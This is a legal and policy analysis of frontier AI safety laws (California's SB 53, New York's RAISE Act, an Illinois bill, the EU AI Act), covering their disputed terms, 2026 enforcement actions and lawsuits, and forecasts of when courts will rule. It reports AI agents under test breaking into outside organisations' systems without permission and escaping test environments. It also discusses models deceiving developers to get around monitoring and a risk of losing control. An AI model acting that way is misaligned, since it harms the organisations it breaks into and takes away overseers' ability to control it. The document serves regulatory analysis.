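The state laws define their central term, catastrophic risk, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

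The numbers in these laws are clearer than terms such as "material" and "foreseeable." Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model will contribute to $100 billion of damage. The developer could call the risk immaterial because the event is unlikely. The attorney general could answer that the expected damage is $1 billion, and that nobody would ignore such a risk in a chemical plant. "Foreseeable" is also open to dispute, because it could mean what the company's own tests showed or what any competent expert would have expected.

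Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price cannot. The statute gives no method for valuing the data.

### Which incidents developers must report

In 2026, AI agents being tested at leading developers gained access to outside organisations' computer systems without permission. California officials said the best-known incident, in July, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said California should have kept an earlier, broader bill that the governor had vetoed.

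SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

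The second kind has at least two plausible readings. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when more than 50 people are hurt or the damage passes $1 billion. On a broader reading, the risk materialises once a model takes the dangerous action, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that could have caused damage on that scale, and any resulting harm is reportable. The narrow reading fits the definition's numbers better, but the broad one fits the legislature's stated aim of alerting officials early, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

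The fourth kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its monitors during a test of its hacking skills, a developer might argue that the whole test is exempt. The wording favours the opposite view, since "this behavior" refers to deception and the test was designed to elicit hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which may be harder than defeating the developer's argument.

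SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower chapter also covers theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage. An employee who handles such thefts may therefore qualify for protection even though the company has no duty to report them.

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last item omits the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a regulator could argue that an agent causes a serious incident by opening one protected file of personal data. Providers would reply that the word "serious" in the defined term limits every item in the list.

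The definition also uses the term AI "system", meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, while the duty to report falls on providers of models. A provider could argue that a model being tested is not yet part of a system. Signatories to the code of practice have also agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so an event can be reportable in the EU but not in California.

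### Models that nobody outside can use yet

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that lab incidents raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act's text supports both answers.

Developers can point to an article that excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model being placed on the market, and to the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. The Commission can point to the duty to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the parties could dispute whether an agent that escapes a closed environment is being tested in such conditions.

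The Commission took the broader view in its guidelines of July 2025. Under them, a model's life starts with its main training run, and later versions built on that run count as the same model. An experimental version of a model already on sale would therefore be covered. A completely new model would be a harder case. The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice.

A company may also use a model internally for months without selling it. The act's preamble suggests that purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products would have trouble showing that this use is not essential, but could argue that human engineers would have written the code without the model.

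The state laws deal with internal use more directly. A developer's framework must cover risks from its internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving someone the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count.

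Several shorter phrases in the state laws could matter as much as the main definitions:

| Phrase | Reading that asks less of developers | Reading that asks more |
|---|---|---|
| "Arising from a single incident" | Each attack counts separately | A linked series of attacks counts as one |
| Use a model "extensively internally" | Most of the staff use it | A few people run it on a large scale |
| Within 15 days of "discovering" an incident (California) | From the day the company decides the event qualifies | From the day it learns the facts |
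| Redactions "necessary" to protect trade secrets | Anything a rival would find useful | Only what would cause real damage if published |
| Penalty "per violation" | One for each faulty document | One for each day or each statement |

New York and Illinois avoided the dispute over "discovering" by letting their 72-hour reporting period start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

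### Who becomes responsible by changing a model

Many firms adapt someone else's model by training it further on their own data. Such a firm can become a provider under the AI Act, but the act does not specify how much it has to change the model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Most firms would use far less. A firm that removes a model's safety training with a tiny amount of computation would stay below the threshold, so critics can argue that the test should depend on how the model's risks change.

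In California the argument would be about whose computation counts. Suppose a company takes a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds another 10^23. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later modifications, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to train a frontier model, which suggests that the company is not one.

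The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed (passed by one chamber), defines a frontier developer more loosely, as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those words could refer to the computing power the company used or merely to what the model needed. The difference would matter most to large companies that build on other firms' models, because the penalties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

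Developers also have to report again when they "substantially" modify their own models. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to count. Each company therefore writes the test for one of its own legal duties, and courts would have to decide whether they can reject a test that is too lenient.

### When a safety framework is misleading

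SB 53 bans a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. A developer is exempt if it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for what it said. But failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation with no good-faith exception. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore avoid a penalty for wrongly saying it complied but still be penalized for failing to comply.

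The first public dispute of this kind began five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk. The watchdog group Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both positions.

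OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it said the extra safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive way to measure this.

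The parties disagree on whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. If the report changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days under SB 53 to publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI could then argue that it had followed the framework as amended. Its critics could reply that a company must amend its framework before departing from it, since otherwise it could excuse any breach by amending the framework afterwards. SB 53 has no rule on whether the amendment must come first.

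A judge could also read the document as a careful member of the public would, or ask what the company meant by it. In contract law, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and the attorney general could argue for doing the same here. Developers would object that a penalty is not a contract claim and that judges usually resolve doubt in favour of someone facing punishment.

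Such a ruling might not help other companies much, because each has its own framework and must review it at least once a year. The states also require different levels of detail. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York wants it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

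### Brussels asks questions

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

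The answers to a request like this may show what each company thinks the act covers, though the request itself does not interpret the act. A company that answers fully but says it was not obliged to can still make its argument about unreleased models. Saying little is also risky, because the act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

In an open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to go further, with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. A provider can challenge a Commission fine directly in the General Court.

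The Court of Justice received its first question about the AI Act much earlier, in November 2024. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a court in Sofia asked about a phone company's automated calculation of charges and a customer's right to an explanation. The case is about decisions that affect individuals, so an answer would not define "systemic risk" or "serious incident".

### California uses older laws

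California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI after the July incident. His office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, ignoring warning signs and failing to follow its own internal policies.

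According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

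SB 53 seems designed for accusations that a developer broke its own safety policies. One reason for using older laws instead may be that the state had already said the July incident was not reportable. The Unfair Competition Law is also easier to use against misleading statements, because the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, and a company's good faith is no defence.

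The penalties could also be larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so penalties for 400 violations could equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. Judges have wide discretion over what counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

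SB 53 could still enter the case in two ways. The state could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. OpenAI could also use SB 53 in its defense. California courts do not let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that a more specific law permits, and OpenAI could argue that SB 53 permits reasonable statements made in good faith. The state would reply that SB 53 merely declines to punish such statements, and that the duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws. A judge who had to decide between these arguments would be the first to interpret the misleading-statement rule.

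If the court decides the case on public nuisance alone, or the parties settle, the terms in SB 53 will be no clearer. Something similar happened in *Gonzalez v. Google*, where the Supreme Court decided the case under another law and did not interpret Section 230.

Four non-profit organisations filed a broader suit in the same court that month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. To support this, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors about the possible scale of a catastrophic incident.

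This suit tests whether anyone except the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and New York's law expressly creates no private right of action. Because California's restriction mentions only the penalty, private plaintiffs can argue that they may still seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2013 the Supreme Court of California let customers use that law to enforce a federal banking statute, even though Congress had removed their right to sue under the statute itself. Developers will answer that legislators wanted a single enforcer and that private suits would defeat that purpose.

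The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing it had to divert resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. If the non-profits succeed, many more people could bring cases on the disputed terms, as happened in Illinois after *Rosenbach*.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX, attacked a different California law. AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued in federal court in the last days of 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak, and leave it guessing how much detail a summary needs.

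In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. The third argument comes closest to a dispute over meaning, but it is still a challenge to the law's validity. A court can reject it by finding that an ordinary company would roughly understand what to publish, without defining a sufficient summary. A court would need to define one only if the attorney general accused a company of publishing too little.

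### How developers have responded

Most developers first had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice. The Commission listed about two dozen signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

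Signing the code makes enforcement more predictable. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies must show that they comply with the act in some other way and can expect more questions. In exchange, signatories accept some duties that a court might not have found in the act, such as the broader list of reportable incidents. Meta, which refused to sign, still has the same duties under the act but kept the right to argue for a narrower reading of them, as it did with its legal grounds for advertising under the GDPR.

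The state laws give developers less reason to be cautious than the AI Act does. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million under the AI Act and $1 million per violation in California. On Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, a developer might risk the California fine if following the strict reading of its framework would delay an important model by even a few days. Concern for its reputation and the chance of a much larger claim under older laws encourage caution, and the November suit has probably made such a claim seem more likely.

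The lawsuits may also affect what developers write in their frameworks. A specific promise gives the attorney general something to enforce, and a detailed account of a company's fears gives plaintiffs material to quote. A vague framework reduces both risks, as long as it still describes every subject on the state's list. New York's regulator can respond to vague frameworks, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lets it write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Illinois will rely on auditors, who from 2028 must report whether a developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the engrossed bill also leaves undefined.

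## When to expect rulings on the frontier AI laws

Courts will probably not interpret the main terms of the frontier AI laws before 2029, and legislators may well rewrite some of those terms first. Forecasters have published little, if anything, about when judges will rule on these laws, so the percentages below are based on past cases and adjusted for what is different about AI. They are judgements, and someone working from the same cases could reasonably put several of them ten points higher or lower.

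### The closest past cases

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so a provider would challenge the Commission's decisions in the General Court. The closest precedents are the challenges under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The GDPR is a weaker guide because most of its disputes began in the member states. A national court could still hear a case about a model, for example if a firm sued its supplier over missing documentation, and could then refer a question to the Court of Justice.

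Illinois's biometric law is the obvious comparison for the state laws, since a state supreme court also had the final say on its meaning. But its rulings came from private suits, whereas all three states leave enforcement of their frontier laws to the attorney general.

Texas did the same with its biometric law. The law dates from at least 2009, but the attorney general didn't sue under it until 2022. Meta, the defendant, settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, so no appeals court interpreted the law in that case.

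Federal courts make the final decision only on whether a state law violates the U.S. Constitution and whether federal law overrides (preempts) it.

### A ruling on the AI Act

The duties for general-purpose models will be three years and four months old at the end of 2028 and five years and four months old at the end of 2030. Of the EU references, excluding the two that judges sent before the GDPR applied, the Court of Justice had settled none by the earlier age and 18 percent by the later one. Those were well-known disputes that had already reached the Court, so an ordinary clause would be less likely to be settled that soon.

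A first judgment from the General Court can come sooner than a final ruling. ByteDance got one 14 months after the Digital Markets Act began to apply, but that case was about whether the act covered ByteDance, which the Commission decides early. A dispute over a duty usually starts when the Commission finds a breach. The Commission fined Meta almost two years after the act began to apply. A fine that took as long after the AI Office's enforcement powers start in August 2026 would come in July 2028.

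Four things have to happen before an EU court rules on one of the duties:

| Step | In time for the end of 2028 | In time for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission takes a decision that a provider can challenge | 40% (by the end of 2027) | 65% (by mid-2028) |
| The provider sues and does not withdraw | 65% | 75% |
| The General Court rules by the deadline | 25% | 75% |
| The judgment interprets a duty | 60% | 75% |
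| All four | 4% | 27% |

Judging by Meta's fine, there is roughly an even chance of a comparable decision by mid-2028. The estimate for the first step is higher because the Commission can also reject a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, or restrict a model. Refusing to answer an information request is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

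Three of the first six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act sued over their designation. A fine gives a company more reason to sue than designation does. But under the AI Act a provider can offer commitments, and if the Commission made them binding, the matter would end without a judgment.

The figure for 2028 is low because of the third step. ByteDance got its judgment in eight months under an expedited procedure, while Zalando, Meta and Apple waited 26 to 32 months. At that slower pace, even a case filed in December 2026 would not end until 2029. The last step accounts for judgments that decide only procedural questions. WhatsApp spent four and a half years in the EU courts just establishing that it could sue.

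The possibility of a question from a national court, or of a late case that moves unusually fast, adds perhaps one percentage point for 2028 and three for 2030, which brings the forecast to 5 percent by the end of 2028 and 30 percent by the end of 2030. For 2030, adding ten points to the probability of every step would raise the product from 27 to 46 percent, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15.

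A final answer from the Court of Justice will take longer. The chance that it rules on one of these duties by the end of 2030 is about 7 percent. To leave time for an appeal before then, the General Court would have to rule by about mid-2029.

### A ruling on California's SB 53

An Illinois appeals court first interpreted the state's biometric law nine years after it took effect. SB 53 will have been in effect for three years at the end of 2028 and five at the end of 2030, so the Illinois and Texas records both suggest a near-zero chance of a ruling by either date. But cases have come sooner in California, and either of the two suits filed in San Francisco in November could put a term of SB 53 before a judge.

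| Step | In time for the end of 2028 | In time for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody relies on a term of SB 53 in a lawsuit | 55% | 80% |
| The trial judge rules on the term before any settlement | 45% | 55% |
| An appeals court decides the case by the deadline | 15% | 40% |
| The appeals court interprets the term | 65% | 65% |
| All four | 2% | 11% |

The third step is the hardest. In California a party normally has to wait for the trial court's final judgment before appealing. An appeals court can intervene earlier but rarely does. Settlement is the other big obstacle, and Meta's $17 billion agreement with the states over social media shows that even a very large case can end that way.

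While deciding whether the law is valid, the Ninth Circuit could also ask the Supreme Court of California what a term means, as the Seventh Circuit asked the Supreme Court of Illinois in the White Castle case. That possibility adds about one percentage point to the estimate for 2030, bringing it to 12 percent. The estimates for New York and Illinois should be lower because their laws have not yet taken effect.

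### Will legislators get there first?

State legislatures have been quick to change AI laws. New York replaced most of its frontier law before it took effect. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. The governor signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Seven weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be partly preempted. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that federal officials were objecting to rules Colorado had already repealed.

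California has a motive to amend SB 53, since officials concluded that the law did not require anyone to report the hacks of July 2026. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to some of its definitions every year from 2027. But industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), and the same companies would lobby against a stricter version. A reasonable estimate is a 40 percent chance that California rewrites at least one disputed term by the end of 2028, and 55 percent by the end of 2030.

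Congress could also displace the state laws. President Trump tried to do much of this alone with a December 2025 executive order, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor the Federal Trade Commission can preempt state law without Congress. The order largely failed to deter states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

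The leading proposals in Congress have left more and more room for the states. In June 2026 two House members released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 requires. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, called instead for "floor preemption", which would let stricter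 state laws stand.

The November elections favour Trahan's version because Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Smith thinks the result could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). A bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026), and the administration wants light regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both support a federal bill, but Congress has not passed it (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

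These conditions suggest about a 30 percent chance of a federal frontier law by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030, when a new president will have been in office for nearly two years. Such a law would have slightly less than an even chance of displacing SB 53's disputed terms, because a law that only set minimum standards would leave most of them in place. The chance of preemption is therefore 15 percent by the end of 2028 and 22 percent by the end of 2030.

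Combining these figures with California's own amendments gives a probability of 49 percent by the end of 2028 and 65 percent by the end of 2030, if the two are independent. Allowing for the chance that an appeals court rules first lowers the 2030 figure to about 60 percent.

Preemption would also start new disputes. If Congress kept the ban on "new" obligations, California could argue that SB 53 is exempt because it predates the ban, while developers could argue that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties. If Congress set a federal floor instead, the dispute would be over which state laws are more protective. Federal courts would settle both questions, and only 7 percent of the past American disputes counted reached a final answer within five years.

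The EU is less likely to change its law before a court interprets it. The Commission has to report on the whole AI Act by August 2029, just after a European election, and any resulting amendment would probably arrive after 2030. The Commission can adjust the computation threshold on its own. The chance that legislators rewrite one of the duties for general-purpose models before a court interprets it is about 10 percent by the end of 2028 and 20 percent by the end of 2030.

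### Challenges to the laws' validity

Federal courts will probably rule on whether a state frontier law is valid before any state appeals court interprets one. The Justice Department has already sued over Colorado's law. It also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A judge took less than three months to rule on xAI's request to suspend California's training-data law.

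There is perhaps a 50 percent chance that somebody challenges one of the three frontier laws early enough for a ruling by the end of 2028, and about an 80 percent chance that such a challenge gets at least a first ruling in time. The chance of a ruling by that date is therefore about 40 percent. It rises to only about 55 percent by the end of 2030, because the next administration may drop the campaign against state laws.

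| Event | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| An EU court interprets a duty for general-purpose models | 5% | 30% |
| The Court of Justice does so | 1% | 7% |
| EU legislators rewrite one of those duties first | 10% | 20% |
| A California appeals court interprets a term of SB 53 | 2% | 12% |
| Amendment or preemption changes a disputed term of SB 53 first | 49% | 60% |
| A federal court rules on whether a state frontier law is valid | 40% | 55% |

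### Rulings about old models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By July, OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models capable enough to break into another company. If a court ruled in 2030 on whether OpenAI followed its framework in February 2026, it would be interpreting a document that SB 53 had required the company to review four times since then.

AI may also change faster over the next four years than it did over the last four. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company's models in development are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market, and that developers are trying to get models to build the next generation. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration leads to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The state is trying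 to win a case, and the employees give no date. But if they are even roughly right, the period that worries them will be over before any court of last resort has defined "serious incident" or "catastrophic risk".

### The case against relying on old laws

Frontier AI may be an unusual case for these comparisons because it involves only a few companies. A regulator can deal with all of them at once, which speeds up the start, as when the Commission designated the first gatekeepers within four months. But there will also be few cases, and each one that settles removes a large share of the chances for a ruling.

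A provider facing a fine of 3 percent of its worldwide turnover would probably appeal as far as it could. But high stakes have also produced the largest settlements, including Anthropic's over pirated books. Companies also have one less reason to fight under the frontier laws, because only one public body can enforce each law, which makes many similar suits less likely.

Political urgency is the best reason to expect faster rulings. California sued OpenAI four months after the July incident, far less time than the Irish regulator took to finish its WhatsApp case. The Supreme Court also moved faster in the TikTok case because a ban was about to take effect. Urgency may keep growing. One bipartisan bill, described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems.

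However, the TikTok case was about whether a law was valid. Legislators also feel urgency, which makes them more likely to amend a law before a court rules on its original wording. Congress has not yet gone very far, though members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). At a lawyers' meeting in California, the federal district's chief judge asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the problem to the courts, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

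AI could also speed up legal work. If it halved the time spent on briefing and opinion-writing in a typical federal appeal, the 33.6 months between the original filing and the appeals ruling would shrink by about four and a half months, or 13 percent. Lawyers could save more time in the trial court, where they sort through millions of documents. But most of the wait under the GDPR came before any question reached the Court of Justice, while regulators investigated and firms negotiated. Cheaper legal work would also let more people sue, which would add to the courts' caseload.

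These objections justify somewhat higher estimates than the historical record alone would give, and the estimates for the early steps already include some of this increase. The upper figure of 46 percent for an EU judgment by the end of 2030 is appropriate for readers who find the argument about urgency fully convincing.

### What developers will probably do meanwhile

Developers will most likely continue disputed practices they can't easily do without, mainly testing and using unreleased models internally, and argue about the law later, as Meta did with personalised advertising. Developers will probably publish everything on the states' lists, but in fairly general wording. Few will stay out of the EU or California, because both markets are too big, though some may release particular features there late.

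How openly developers deal with regulators will depend on the penalty for withholding information. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Developers have more reason to answer the European Commission fully, because it can fine them for an incomplete answer alone.

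OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. This complaint could become a legal defence. If all the large developers test models in similar ways, judges may come to treat that shared practice as reasonable care, as Edelman's work on employers would predict.

Companies will also lobby. Those that support a federal bill have good reason to want one set of duties instead of three, and a company facing an enforcement action by the attorney general under SB 53 would gain most from preemption.

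### Drafting choices that shortened the wait

Expedited review has produced the fastest rulings, but legislators have mostly used it for challenges to a law's validity. Congress's approach to local telephone competition is a better model for settling disputed terms. It set a deadline for the regulator's rules and let challenges go directly to an appeals court. A frontier AI law could do the same for an agency's definition of "catastrophic risk". Since *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to expressly authorize the agency to define the term if it wanted courts to respect its definition.

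Binding rules help most when an agency must keep them up to date. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires the Librarian of Congress to decide every three years which users may break digital locks on copyrighted works. New York's regulator could use its rule-making power in the same way. The European Commission can give the EU's code of practice general validity, but the Court of Justice could still interpret the AI Act differently.

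Fixed thresholds shorten the period of uncertainty for companies far above or below them. Few people doubt that a model trained with 10^27 operations falls under the AI Act's strictest rules. Companies close to a threshold argue about how to count rather than what the law means. Zalando, for example, is still litigating how to count its users. Thresholds also go out of date, so they need regular revision.

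Review clauses have the weakest record of settling disputed terms. The GDPR has required a report from the Commission every four years since 2020, but legislators have yet to change any of its disputed definitions. Such clauses don't require anyone to act on the reports. By contrast, the US exemptions for digital locks expire after three years, so the Librarian of Congress has to decide on them again.
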